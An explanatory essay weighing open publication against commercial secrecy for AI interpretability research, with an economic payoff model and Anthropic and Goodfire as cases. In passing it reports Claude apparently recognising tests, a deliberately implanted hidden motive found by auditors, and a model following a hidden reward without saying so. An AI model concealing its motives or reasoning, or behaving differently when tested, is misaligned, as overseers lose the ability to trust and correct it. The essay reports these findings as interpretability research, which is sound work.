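# Sharing AI interpretability research or keeping it as a commercial advantage

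## What interpretability research produces and what can be shared

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour by examining the computations inside it. Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude. University groups, non-profits, independent researchers and the companies that build and sell the most capable models all do this research. A company that discovers something about its own model can publish the result, keep it private, or share it with a few parties. Governments and donors could also choose to fund the work outside these companies.

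### Why a trained model is opaque

A programmer who adds a tipping button to a delivery app can point to the lines of code that make it work, but nobody can do this for a language model. Engineers choose the model's general structure and the text it trains on, and an automatic procedure then adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts text well. The engineers have all the numbers but no explanation of what any of them is for. Dario Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that such systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he takes from Chris Olah, his co-founder at Anthropic.

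Interpretability researchers start from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. For the word "Dallas", for example, a model computes a list of thousands of numbers at each of its many layers. A single number rarely has a meaning that a person could name, because the model represents more concepts than the list has numbers. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activations that each correspond to a recognisable concept. When Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

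Researchers find features by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations down into features. Anthropic's team found over 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, though Amodei thinks that even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts. Circuit tracing maps how features influence one another as the model produces an output. If a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" triggers "Austin". A probe is a simpler tool, a classifier trained on activations to detect one property. A company could run one during every conversation to flag requests for help with a weapon.

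These methods have moved closer to daily use. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has shifted in the past year from the long-term goal of fully explaining models towards work that can help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason he gives is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less.

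Who can use this research depends on whether the model's parameters are public. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, run it on their own machines and record every activation. Outsiders can see only the inputs and outputs of a closed model such as Claude.

### A tool that turns activations into text

Experts still have to interpret features and circuits. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that step in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their tool, which Anthropic announced in May 2026, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. An autoencoder compresses its input and then reconstructs the input from the compressed form, which in a natural language autoencoder (NLA) is text.

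The tool has two parts, both of which begin as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer takes one activation, inserted into its prompt where a word would normally stand, and generates a description of up to about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). The activation reconstructor receives only that description and computes an activation from it. Write h for the original activation and ĥ for the rebuilt one. Training tries to make the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² small. The reconstructor learns this by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement: it generates descriptions, each description earns a higher reward the closer ĥ comes to h, and training makes the better-rewarded descriptions more likely. The team reports success as the fraction of variance explained,

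FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation and E stands for an average over many texts. A score of 0 means that the reconstructor did no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 means a perfect reconstruction.

This objective does not require the verbalizer's text to be readable or true. In some early runs, the output became garbled while the FVE kept rising. To address this, the team gave both parts a warm start by first training them on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Each summary described several features of a text snippet that a model might use to predict the next word. The warm start alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the reinforcement stage raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

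Anthropic used the tool on Claude before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the tool's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. This led the team to faulty training examples, in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's plain-language account, reports that the descriptions indicated Claude had recognized it was being tested on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Anthropic also had automated auditors try to uncover a motive that researchers had deliberately trained into a Claude model. Without access to the training data, the auditors succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it.

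The descriptions also contain made-up details. For a couplet about a rabbit, one description included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes that recur across neighbouring words, and try to confirm them with another method.

### Six things a company can share

"Sharing" such work can mean at least six different things, and they do not all benefit the same people.

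| What the company shares | What an outsider can newly do | What a rival gains |
|---|---|---|
| The finding | Look for the same fault in other models | A free warning |
| The method | Rebuild the technique for any model whose activations are within reach | The technique, for use on its own model |
| The code | Run and alter the training without writing it from scratch | Engineering time |
| Tools trained for open-weight models | Experiment at once, and test whether the method works as described | Little, unless the open model is its own |
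| Tools trained for the company's own model | Read the internals of a product that people use | A view of how a competitor's product works |
| Internal access to that model | Build independent tools and check the company's claims | The chance to study the product from the inside |

For the NLA, Anthropic shared the findings, the method, the code and a set of tools for open-weight models. It kept private the tools it had trained for Claude and did not give outsiders access to Claude's internals.

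Readers can use the findings for free. For example, any company that trains on translated text can now search its data for mismatched pairs. Checking a finding is harder. In one experiment, the team asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number. The descriptions mentioned the reward, but the answers never did. The team reports in an appendix that the experiment "appears non-replicable on the public API", the interface through which customers' software uses Claude, and attributes this to sensitivity to sampling settings. Outsiders therefore cannot reproduce the behaviour or the explanation of it.

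The method is probably worth the most to a rival, because the rival can apply it to its own model. The paper gives the objective, the architecture, the full prompt for the warm start, and practical details such as how strongly to scale an activation before inserting it. Outsiders have also used the method. In *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, ceselder reports training an NLA for a newer open-weight model with a different code package, with FVE rising from 53% to about 78% during the reinforcement stage.

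Secrecy probably would not have protected much here. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher, Chalnev, independently arrived at a closely related design. Two others had proposed something similar in 2023. For a competitor, the paper adds evidence that the idea works on a model of Opus 4.6's class, and a record of what went wrong during the research.

The released code makes the method easier for others to use, but they still need the hardware to run it. SourcePulse's *natural_language_autoencoders*, a third-party summary of the code repository, lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use, so competitors can build on the code as freely as students can. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement stage alone took a day and a half on sixteen H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips. A funded university group can probably find those 576 chip-hours, but most students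 cannot.

Already-trained tools spare researchers the expense of training their own. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, kitft's *NLA Models* lists eight free tools: a verbalizer and a reconstructor for each of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The list matches the paper's promise of trained natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for popular open models, and it includes nothing for Claude. For the Qwen model, kitft's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* also names the two public datasets behind the training data. People without the hardware to run these tools can use the Gemma-3-27B and Llama pairs on the website Neuronpedia, with a default limit of 120 requests an hour (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders*).

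Outsiders soon found their own uses for the tools, and some tested them for faults. The post *explaining sae features with foreign natural language* translated 45 features of a Qwen model into Gemma's activation space and obtained plausible descriptions of them from the Gemma verbalizer. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took 1,517 specific claims from descriptions by the released Qwen tool and replaced each with a false alternative. The reconstruction got worse for only about 2% of the claims. Dingeto treats that figure as a lower bound because the test has low sensitivity, but it is clear enough that the reconstruction depends on the gist of a description and hardly at all on its details.

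Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a released reconstructor to judge descriptions of activations. The tool's own description of an activation beat descriptions taken from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It beat copies of itself with one claim falsified only 60.2% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from chance with 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, likewise argue that a text can hold enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

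Anthropic's team had warned that individual claims are often false and that the reconstructor is a weak check on them. The outside tests measured this weakness much more precisely, and Anthropic did not have to run them. It is unclear whether the results hold for Claude, because it is a different model and its tools trained on about 95% ordinary text, while the open-model tools took half of their reinforcement data from chats.

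Answering that question would require the tool for Claude itself, which is hard to share because of how it is designed. A verbalizer starts as a complete copy of the model it reads, so publishing the verbalizer for Opus 4.6 would release a retrained copy of Opus 4.6, and with it much of what Anthropic sells. Sparse autoencoders and probes carry less of that risk, but they need activations as input, and customers who see only text don't have these. Anthropic could host the verbalizer and return descriptions on request, as Neuronpedia does for open models. But a rival could then observe how Claude represents a problem, and might use the descriptions as training material.

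Internal access means having permission and the technical means to read or change a model's activations, with or without a copy of its parameters. It would let outsiders repeat the experiments the team used to support its claims. In one, Claude was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description of its activations at that point mentioned a rabbit. The team rewrote the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to Claude's activations. The rhyme changed as intended roughly half the time.

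Nobody can repeat this through the public interface. Nor can an outsider there:

- obtain a description of any Claude activation, or train an independent tool to produce one;
- run Dingeto's or Denamganaï's test on the tool for Opus 4.6;
- check the 26% figure for SWE-bench Verified.

The Russian answers show that even internal access has limits, since a search of the training data settled that case. A company can withhold its data while releasing everything else.

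### Four positions

Rivals gain a lot from the method and the code because they already have models to use them on. Independent researchers can use both on open-weight models, but they lack the tools and access to study the products most people use. There are four positions on who should get what and who should pay.

Supporters of open publication argue that companies should release their interpretability results to everyone, because AI systems will be safer if many people can check and improve the methods for understanding them. Supporters of keeping results as a commercial advantage argue that a company should be free to profit from what it learns, because profit is a reason to do the research at all. Amodei writes that Anthropic will try to use interpretability "to create a unique advantage", and tells competitors who dislike this to invest more themselves. A third group would share sensitive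 results and model internals only with trusted parties, such as vetted researchers and government institutes, because outsiders need to check the companies' claims but full publication could help attackers or reckless competitors. A fourth group argues that governments and donors should pay for research outside the companies, because the public needs more of it than any company has reason to fund, and needs it from people who do not sell the models.

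## The case for publishing openly

People who want companies to publish their interpretability research argue, as economists long have, that restricting the use of a discovery is wasteful because letting one more person use it costs almost nothing. They add that a fault in one company's AI model can hurt people who never chose to use it. A well-known weakness of the economic argument is that somebody has to pay for the discovery in the first place.

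### Which results are public goods

A public good is non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can easily keep others from using it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples. An oil reserve is neither, so it is a private good. Ocean fish are a common good, because anyone can catch them but each catch leaves fewer for others. Satellite networks and academic journals are club goods, because another subscriber takes nothing from the rest but the owner can lock out people who don't pay.

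Most interpretability results are non-rivalrous. Ten laboratories can use the NLA training objective at once without interfering with each other. Whether the owner can exclude people varies. Once Anthropic published the NLA method, it could no longer stop a competitor or a student from using it, so the method became a public good. So did the code and the tools for open-weight models.

The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 is more like a club good with Anthropic as its only member. Anthropic could let others use it, which would take some computing time, or keep everyone else out. Internal access to Claude is also excludable, and it is partly rivalrous because each visiting researcher uses chips and staff time.

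The public-good argument is therefore strongest for findings, methods and code. It is weaker for tools a company has trained on its own closed model, where the case for release depends more on the need to check the company's claims.

### The classic argument about basic research

Richard Nelson set out the economics of basic research in 1959, and Kenneth Arrow developed a broader version in 1962. Nelson compared the value of research to society with its value to the company that pays for it. The two can be close for a predictable invention, such as a cheaper way to make a product the company already sells. They can be further apart for basic research, which often proves useful in areas nobody expected.

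Nelson's example was Louis Pasteur, who accidentally gave some chickens a weak strain of cholera. They fell ill and recovered. Rather than waste them, he later gave them a fresh culture that should have killed them, and when they stayed healthy, he tried to find out why. Companies can rarely count on profiting from such surprises, so they will pay for too little of the research that produces them. Nelson preferred that universities do basic research. Albuquerque (2008), in *Apresentação*, an introduction to a Brazilian reprint of the 1959 paper, attributes this preference to the fact that universities communicate results freely and have incentives to publish quickly.

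Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treats research as the production of information, which is hard to sell. Buyers can't judge its value until they know it, and by then they have it for free. Any buyer can also reproduce it at little cost and undercut the seller. Patents solve only part of the problem. Suppose elaborate tests show that a metal resists high heat. Everyone who later uses the metal for its heat resistance is using the test results, and so is an inventor who gets the idea of testing related metals. No one could write a patent law that determines what each of them owes.

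Keeping a discovery secret also has problems. The company that made it may not be the one best able to use it, and using it productively reveals at least part of it. Employees who change jobs spread it further.

Arrow's argument leaves a conflict between spreading information and rewarding those who produce it. Information that already exists should be free, apart from the cost of passing it on, so that everyone who can benefit will use it. But if it is free, nobody earns anything by producing it. A company can profit from its research by charging for a discovery or keeping it secret, but then others use the discovery too little.

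Arrow expected companies to invest too little in research because it is risky, they capture only part of its value, and a result costs the same to produce however many people use it. He expected the shortfall to be worst for basic research, whose results are mainly used in further research.

He also favored openness because he thought it would improve the research itself. Early on, nobody knows which approach will succeed, so it makes sense to try many and drop the weaker ones as evidence comes in. Each decision about what to try next should draw on everything anyone has learned. If companies see only their own experiments, they will spend money on approaches that a rival already knows don't work. The NLA paper's account of its failed early runs can help other teams avoid repeating them.

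This argument fits basic interpretability research better than applied work. How a network represents more concepts than it has neurons is a basic question, and the answer would be useful mainly to other researchers. A probe that flags weapons requests in one company's chatbot is closer to ordinary product development, and the company has its own reasons to pay for it. The argument probably covers less of the Anthropic team's output than it did before the shift towards near-term work that Lindsey describes.

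Nelson (2006) returned to the subject almost half a century later in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*. He still thought that basic findings should stay open, but he took back two of his assumptions, including that nobody could patent a scientific finding. By 2006 inventors held patents on purified proteins and isolated genes, and some had used their patents to keep competing researchers out.

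He had also thought that basic research paid little attention to practical uses, but he changed his mind after studying the transistor. William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories built an amplifier that worked, but not as they had predicted, and this puzzle led Shockley to new semiconductor theory. Language models pose a similar puzzle.

Nelson's remaining argument is mostly that a technology advances fastest when many people with competing ideas work on it, and that anyone who controls the underlying science can decide who takes part. Secrecy may restrict participation more than a patent does, since a patent at least describes the invention.

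### An example with three developers

Suppose three companies develop AI models, and an interpretability project costs $5 million. Each developer that can use the result gains $4 million, perhaps because it finds faults sooner, and its customers gain $3 million from a more reliable product. A developer that keeps the result secret also takes $2 million worth of business from each rival without it. In the table, "Society" means the three developers and their customers.

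| What happens | Each investor | Each rival without a project | All customers | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody invests | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One invests and publishes | 4 − 5 = −1 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| One invests in secret | 4 + 2 + 2 − 5 = 3 | −2 | 3 | 2 |
| All three invest in secret | 4 − 5 = −1 | – | 9 | 6 |

Society does best when one developer pays for the research and publishes it, but that developer loses 1 while its rivals gain 4 each. If it keeps the result secret, it gains 3. The business it takes from rivals adds nothing to society's total, because the money only moves between companies.

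As long as nobody publishes, investing in secret beats not investing, whatever the other two do:

- If both rivals are idle, the developer earns 3 by investing and 0 by staying out.
- If one rival has a secret result, it earns 1 by investing and loses 2 by staying out.
- If both rivals have one, it loses 1 by investing and 4 by staying out.

Each developer does better by 3 if it invests in every case, so all three invest. Together they spend 15 on a result that one of them could have produced for 5, and each loses 1. The developers would have been better off if none had invested, although their customers gain 9.

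If a rival publishes, however, a developer that has not paid for the research gains 4, while one that has paid for its own copy loses 1. The first developer is free-riding, which means using what others paid for without contributing.

Publishing can also bring the developer goodwill from customers or applications from talented researchers. If this side benefit is worth r and the rivals are idle, a developer that invests and publishes earns r − 1. This beats not investing when r exceeds 1, but it beats secrecy, which earns 3, only when r exceeds 4. With an r of 2 or 3, a developer would therefore prefer publishing to not investing, but would prefer secrecy to both.

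The threshold is 4 because that is the total the company would take from its two rivals by keeping the secret, and r always has to make up for that loss. If one rival has already made the same discovery in secret, r has to exceed only 2. If both have, any positive r is enough, because there is no rival left to take business from. A company usually can't tell how much its rivals know, but if it suspects that they are close behind, it has little reason to keep the result secret.

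The example makes assumptions that favor both sides. It assumes that rivals can use a published method without extra work, though in practice they have to adapt it to their own models. It also assumes that secrets never leak.

### What researchers gain from each other's papers

Interpretability researchers debated publication at length in 2023, and the basic case for publishing had five parts. One was that making advanced AI safe is probably hard enough to need many people who divide up the problem and combine their findings, which is much more difficult if they can't read each other's results. Another was that publishing lets newcomers contribute. A student outside the small circles that share private drafts can't build on research that stays within them.

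Papers bring legitimacy as well. Academics need them for their careers, and a small organisation can show them to grantmakers. The field grows when machine-learning researchers come across interpretability at a conference and start working on it. Finally, publishing improves the research, because researchers explain and check their work more carefully if they expect others to read it, and readers catch some of the remaining mistakes.

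Dingeto and Denamganaï's tests of the NLA are good evidence for the last of these. The evidence for newcomers is weaker, though ceselder's NLA shows that people outside the original team could use the method.

How much secrecy harms interpretability research depends partly on what kind of progress the field needs. If one insight would solve interpretability, a small closed group might find it and lose little by working alone. Some participants in the 2023 debate thought progress would look more like the history of PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks. PyTorch improved because thousands of people complained about it, fixed it and added features, and a single company's research team can't supply that many users.

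Others replied that most readers of a popular machine-learning paper want to make models more capable, which is one reason some researchers would share results only with people they trust. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) considered interpretability "relatively unproblematic to publish" and contrasted it with some research on defending models against attack, which could teach attackers how to get past the defences.

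### When one developer's failure harms everyone

Most of the economic argument also applies to research on batteries, but with AI, a failure at any one developer could also harm people who have nothing to do with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have weaker incentives to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many of the potential harms from AI fall on third parties. For example, when someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without their consent, the product's price doesn't reflect the harm to the victim.

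The three-developer example can include such harms. Suppose each developer without the result has a 1 in 20 chance of causing an accident that costs outsiders 100, and using the result removes the risk. Each uninformed developer then costs society 5 on average. If nobody invests, society's total falls from 0 to −15. If one developer invests and keeps the result secret, two remain uninformed, and the total falls from 2 to −8. If it publishes, the total stays at 16. The benefit of publishing over secrecy has grown from 14 to 24, but the investor earns the same as before in each case, so it still earns more by keeping the result secret.

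Blomquist and colleagues make the same point about AI safety in general, arguing that a company pays the full cost of its safety measures but captures only part of the benefit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that because AI risks are global, coalitions can usually address them better than individual companies or countries. It aims to encourage the sharing of information "even among competitors where needed". *Position* (2025) applies Arrow's argument directly to the leading AI companies. It proposes that governments require them to release small "analog" versions of their models. Independent researchers could use these versions to develop interpretability tools that also benefit the large models.

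This argument works only if developers use what others publish. The 2026 Singapore statement also says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and calls for stronger incentives and accountability so that developers adopt them. A company that ignores the methods it already has is unlikely to adopt a new one just because someone publishes it. Publishing should help more with faults that developers don't know about and can fix easily, such as the mismatched translations that made Claude answer in Russian.

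### Who pays if everyone can use the result

The main objection to open publication is that each developer will wait for another to pay for the research. In the example, a developer that publishes without any side benefit loses 1, while one that waits for a rival to publish gains 4. If all three must publish whatever they find, and r is below 1, none of them has a financial reason to begin, and society gets 0 instead of 16. The wasteful race in secret was worth 6, so a rule that forces companies to publish could leave society with less knowledge than secrecy would. This is why defenders of commercial advantage emphasize private returns.

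The history of computing gives the objection some support. In Scientific American's *Basic Science Can't Survive without Government Funding*, the founder of Microsoft Research recalls that engineers at Xerox PARC invented the modern graphical user interface, but Apple and Microsoft profited most from it. IBM's researchers found a way to make hard disks hold far more data, but IBM soon lost the disk-drive business to Seagate and Western Digital. He and Bill Gates agreed from the start that basic research was not Microsoft Research's mission, because they could not have justified the cost to investors. He calls it naive to expect profit-driven companies to pay for science that mostly benefits others.

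*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that AI developers will do too little exploratory safety research, because they pay large upfront costs for ideas that spread easily. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. The provider may invest too little in safety because it doesn't receive the full value its investment creates. But competition generally pushes the firms that build on the model to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. The three developers who each pay for the same secret project are in a similar position to these firms.

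Supporters of openness can point out that companies already publish interpretability research. Delaney and colleagues counted 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, and 19 of them were about interpretability. They considered reputation, regulation and the usefulness of the product as incentives for research on safe AI development.

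A reputation for safety helps a company attract staff and customers, and publishing research is one way to earn it. But a technique that makes the product more useful attracts them even if the company keeps it secret, so that benefit is already part of the 4. The benefit of satisfying regulators falls between the 4 and r, since a company might satisfy a regulator without telling its competitors anything. Outsiders' corrections and improvements clearly belong in r, because a company gets them only if it publishes. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that the count also leaves out unpublished work. It shows that r is sometimes large enough, but not how often it falls short.

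Developers may also want their rivals to be safer. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 statement, uses the term "areas of mutual interest" for research and information that developers would share widely out of self-interest. An accident at one company could make customers and governments distrust all of them. If the investor lost an average of 2 in this way for each uninformed rival, it would lose 4 in total, exactly as much as the two rivals together lose from its secrecy. Publishing would then be the better choice for any positive r. Nobody knows the real figure, but it is surely higher for a catastrophic accident than for a minor fault, such as a chatbot answering in the wrong language.

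Another way around free-riding is for the three developers to share the cost of one project. Each then pays about 1.7 for a net gain of about 2.3, compared with a loss of 1 in the secret race. Each would still prefer to let the other two pay. But if one drops out, the remaining two pay 2.5 each and still gain 1.5, so the project can survive one free-rider. If two drop out, it fails unless the last developer keeps the result to itself.

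Nelson suggested cooperative industry laboratories in 1959. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a version in which developers have to buy insurance from a mutual company they own together, which in effect makes them joint funders of safety research. Under the scheme in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), developers choose which research projects to support and the government adds money, giving more to projects that more developers back. Sharing the cost doesn't guarantee open publication, because the members could keep the results within the group and leave universities and smaller companies without access to them.

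One developer might also be large enough to pay for the research alone. Economists call a group "privileged" when one member gains so much from a public good that it will provide the good even if the others contribute nothing. Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to powerful states, but it could also fit a dominant AI company. If the result were worth 6 to the largest of the three developers, it could pay the cost of 5, publish, and still gain 1. But it would earn 5 by keeping the result secret, so its size explains only why it would fund the research, not why it would publish.

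Free-riding also takes effort, because a company needs its own researchers to recognise which of a rival's findings matter and to make them work on a different model. Economists call this ability absorptive capacity. Someone who has never trained an NLA, for example, will probably struggle to explain why a new one produces gibberish. Openly available findings can therefore make a company's own research more valuable, and in some economic models they raise total investment.

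Much of the free-riding problem disappears if researchers don't have to profit from their work. The US National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) considered the theoretical objections to public support for research and still held that markets alone would produce too little knowledge. It also stressed that open exploratory research guides companies' own applied work and makes it more productive. Arrow had argued in 1962 that a government, or some other body that doesn't depend on profit, should finance research whose results ought to be free.

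## The case for keeping a commercial advantage

Defenders of commercial advantage would prefer that companies, rather than governments, pay for interpretability research. They argue that a company will keep paying for the research if it profits from understanding its models, and that its success will push rivals to pay for more of it too.

### Amodei's argument

In April 2025, Amodei said he expected interpretability to give Anthropic a commercial advantage, mainly in industries that place a high value on explanations. His clearest example is mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions, so they can't use a model whose decisions nobody can explain. Companies also avoid using AI in some financial and safety-critical work because they can't tell how badly it might go wrong. A developer that could explain its model and set limits on its errors could sell to these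 customers, and its rivals could not until they had done similar research.

If interpretability work brings in sales, the developer can more easily justify continuing to fund a team that needs chips and skilled staff it could otherwise use to build its next model. Rivals that lost customers would also have a reason to start their own research. The result would be the secret race in the three-developer example, which was wasteful but still better for society than no research.

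Selling the research may also improve it. Tom McGrath is chief scientist of Goodfire, a San Francisco company that sells interpretability tools. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), he complains that most proposed interpretability benchmarks measure things with no clear connection to outcomes that matter. He prefers to judge tools by whether researchers can use them to make training produce the model they want. Paying customers apply much the same test, and will probably leave if the tools fail it.

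Amodei was also worried about time. He was willing to bet that interpretability would reliably diagnose problems in very advanced models within 5 to 10 years, but he thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. That timetable makes funding that grows with the AI industry attractive.

Dario Amodei's own account of Anthropic's history complicates the argument. In March 2025, a month before the essay, he told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that interpretability had no commercial value for about the first four years that Anthropic worked on it (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He said Anthropic paid for a team throughout because understanding these models is "a public good that benefits everyone", and that it published all of the team's work. He was answering a question about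 whether the company's talk of a mission was just marketing, so he had reason to choose a flattering example.

If Amodei's account is accurate, Anthropic paid for the most speculative years of the research without expecting to sell the results. Defenders of commercial advantage can reply that the money still came from investors who hoped to profit from Claude, and that a company may fund a small team out of conviction but not a large one. Few other companies would have had the same conviction, since one of Anthropic's founders was Chris Olah, whom Amodei credits with founding the field.

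There is less evidence for the other half of the argument, that one company's profits will make its rivals invest. Amodei notes that Google DeepMind and OpenAI do some interpretability research and urges them to do more, but he gives no example of a company that invested because a competitor was profiting from it. The closest example in his talk is Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, a set of commitments to strengthen safeguards as models become more capable. He said the other companies followed with their own within months, but Anthropic had published its policy, so this is an example of rivals copying something they could read.

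Amodei also writes that interpretability is more likely to succeed if the whole scientific community works on it. He invites academics and independent researchers, especially neuroscientists, to join, and says much of the work doesn't need huge amounts of computing power. Outside researchers can build only on what companies let them see. His invitation may conflict with the search for a "unique advantage", depending on where that advantage comes from.

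### Secrecy or a head start

A company can gain an advantage by keeping a discovery secret, which works until a rival makes the same discovery or hires someone who knows about it. It can also publish the discovery and still be the first to use it well, because it already has the model, the staff and the computing power. Amodei doesn't say which kind of advantage he has in mind, but the second fits better with his appeal to outside scientists and his claim that Anthropic had published everything up to then.

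How long a head start lasts depends on who is trying to catch up. Academics without access to Claude's activations can never catch up in research on Claude itself. Google DeepMind has its own models, so Anthropic's lead over it lasts only as long as DeepMind's engineers need to get a published method working.

Applying established interpretability techniques to a very large model can take a lot of engineering work. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* (2026) describes doing this with Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. The company's engineers had to modify the software that runs the model to record activations as well, and they then collected 3 billion of them in a single night. Most university groups would struggle to do this, even though the model and the techniques were available to everyone.

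In the comments on his post *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, suggests that the hard parts of using interpretability to train a leading model are getting the method to run on the developer's own systems and finding the exact recipe that suits the model, neither of which an outside company can do. He also doubts that a leading developer would pay an outsider much more than the cost of rediscovering the work, which he guesses is at most about $25 million and probably far less.

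That guess weakens the case for secrecy, because a rich competitor can afford to look for a technique once a successful product has shown that it exists. A head start may not last long either. Another commenter thought adding a probe to a leading company's reinforcement learning would take "at most a few days". Nanda expected it to be more annoying than that but agreed it was feasible.

Even a modest head start could make publishing profitable. In the three-developer example, a developer that publishes loses $1 million because its rivals use the result immediately. If they needed time to catch up, and the developer meanwhile took half of the $4 million in business it could have taken through secrecy, it would earn $1 million. Secrecy would still earn it $3 million, but publishing would be better than not doing the research.

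The commercial argument is much easier to accept in this form, because the company gets paid and outsiders such as Dingeto and Denamganaï can still find mistakes in what it publishes. A defender of secrecy has to show that the company would not have done the research without it, but Anthropic's first four years suggest that at least one company would have.

### Goodfire's attempt to sell interpretability

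Anthropic can pay for interpretability with revenue from Claude. Goodfire has no leading general-purpose model to sell, so it is a better test of whether interpretability can support a business. Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and McGrath founded it in June 2024, according to Contrary Research. McGrath had started DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

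Goodfire raised $7 million in seed funding in August 2024. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) describes the planned product as a tool that would let developers see why a model misbehaves and correct it directly, with less trial and error in prompting and less need for expensive retraining.

At the end of 2024 Goodfire released this product as Ember, an online service. Goodfire ran two of Meta's Llama models on its own servers, trained sparse autoencoders for them, and let customers search for features and turn them up or down. It named Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, and the AI testing organisations Apollo Research and Haize Labs as early users. Goodfire called Ember the first hosted service of its kind, although Neuronpedia claims to have opened the first interpretability API in March 2024.

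Goodfire's Mark Bissell demonstrated what customers were buying in his talk *Why you should care about AI interpretability* (2025). He gave a Llama model his email address and told it never to reveal the address. The model agreed, then gave him the address as soon as he asked. Bissell clicked on the word "confidential" in the model's reply, found a feature for sensitive information, and raised it by about 60%. The model then refused to reveal the address. One refusal doesn't prove that the model would refuse again, but a developer could make this change without rewriting the instructions or retraining the model. Bissell said Rakuten used Ember to detect personal information in several languages.

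In April 2025 Goodfire announced another $50 million in funding, from investors including Anthropic, in *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Amodei wrote in his essay that month that Anthropic was investing in interpretability start-ups, so the company was helping to pay for tools that its competitors might one day buy. Goodfire said it would use the money for research and to develop Ember, by then its flagship product, with customers.

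Ember's public service lasted little more than a year. According to a note on the conference page for Bissell's talk, Goodfire withdrew the API and the demonstration interface in February 2026. Goodfire's funding announcement that month, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, does not mention Ember. It describes a "model design environment" that Goodfire's researchers use themselves and share with customers, and says the company was taking on "a few select design partners". The partners it names include Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research institute. As part of this work, Goodfire examines models trained on biological data for knowledge that scientists don't yet have.

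The announcement gives no reason for the change, which may have been technical. Ember depended on sparse autoencoders, and in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Balsam and McGrath discuss their shift from these to studying the geometry of a model's activations. Ember may also have sold poorly, but Goodfire has not said so.

Investors still backed Goodfire after the withdrawal, and it raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), which reprints the company's press release, has the wrong sum in its headline. In the release, Goodfire calls itself a "neolab", one of a group of companies pursuing model-training breakthroughs that larger developers such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind have neglected. This description sums up the commercial argument, but it comes from a company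 looking for customers.

Goodfire has raised $207 million, but none of its three funding announcements gives its revenue or profit. Its history so far shows that investors will fund interpretability research in the hope of a return, but not yet that customers will pay enough to keep the research going once the investors' money runs out.

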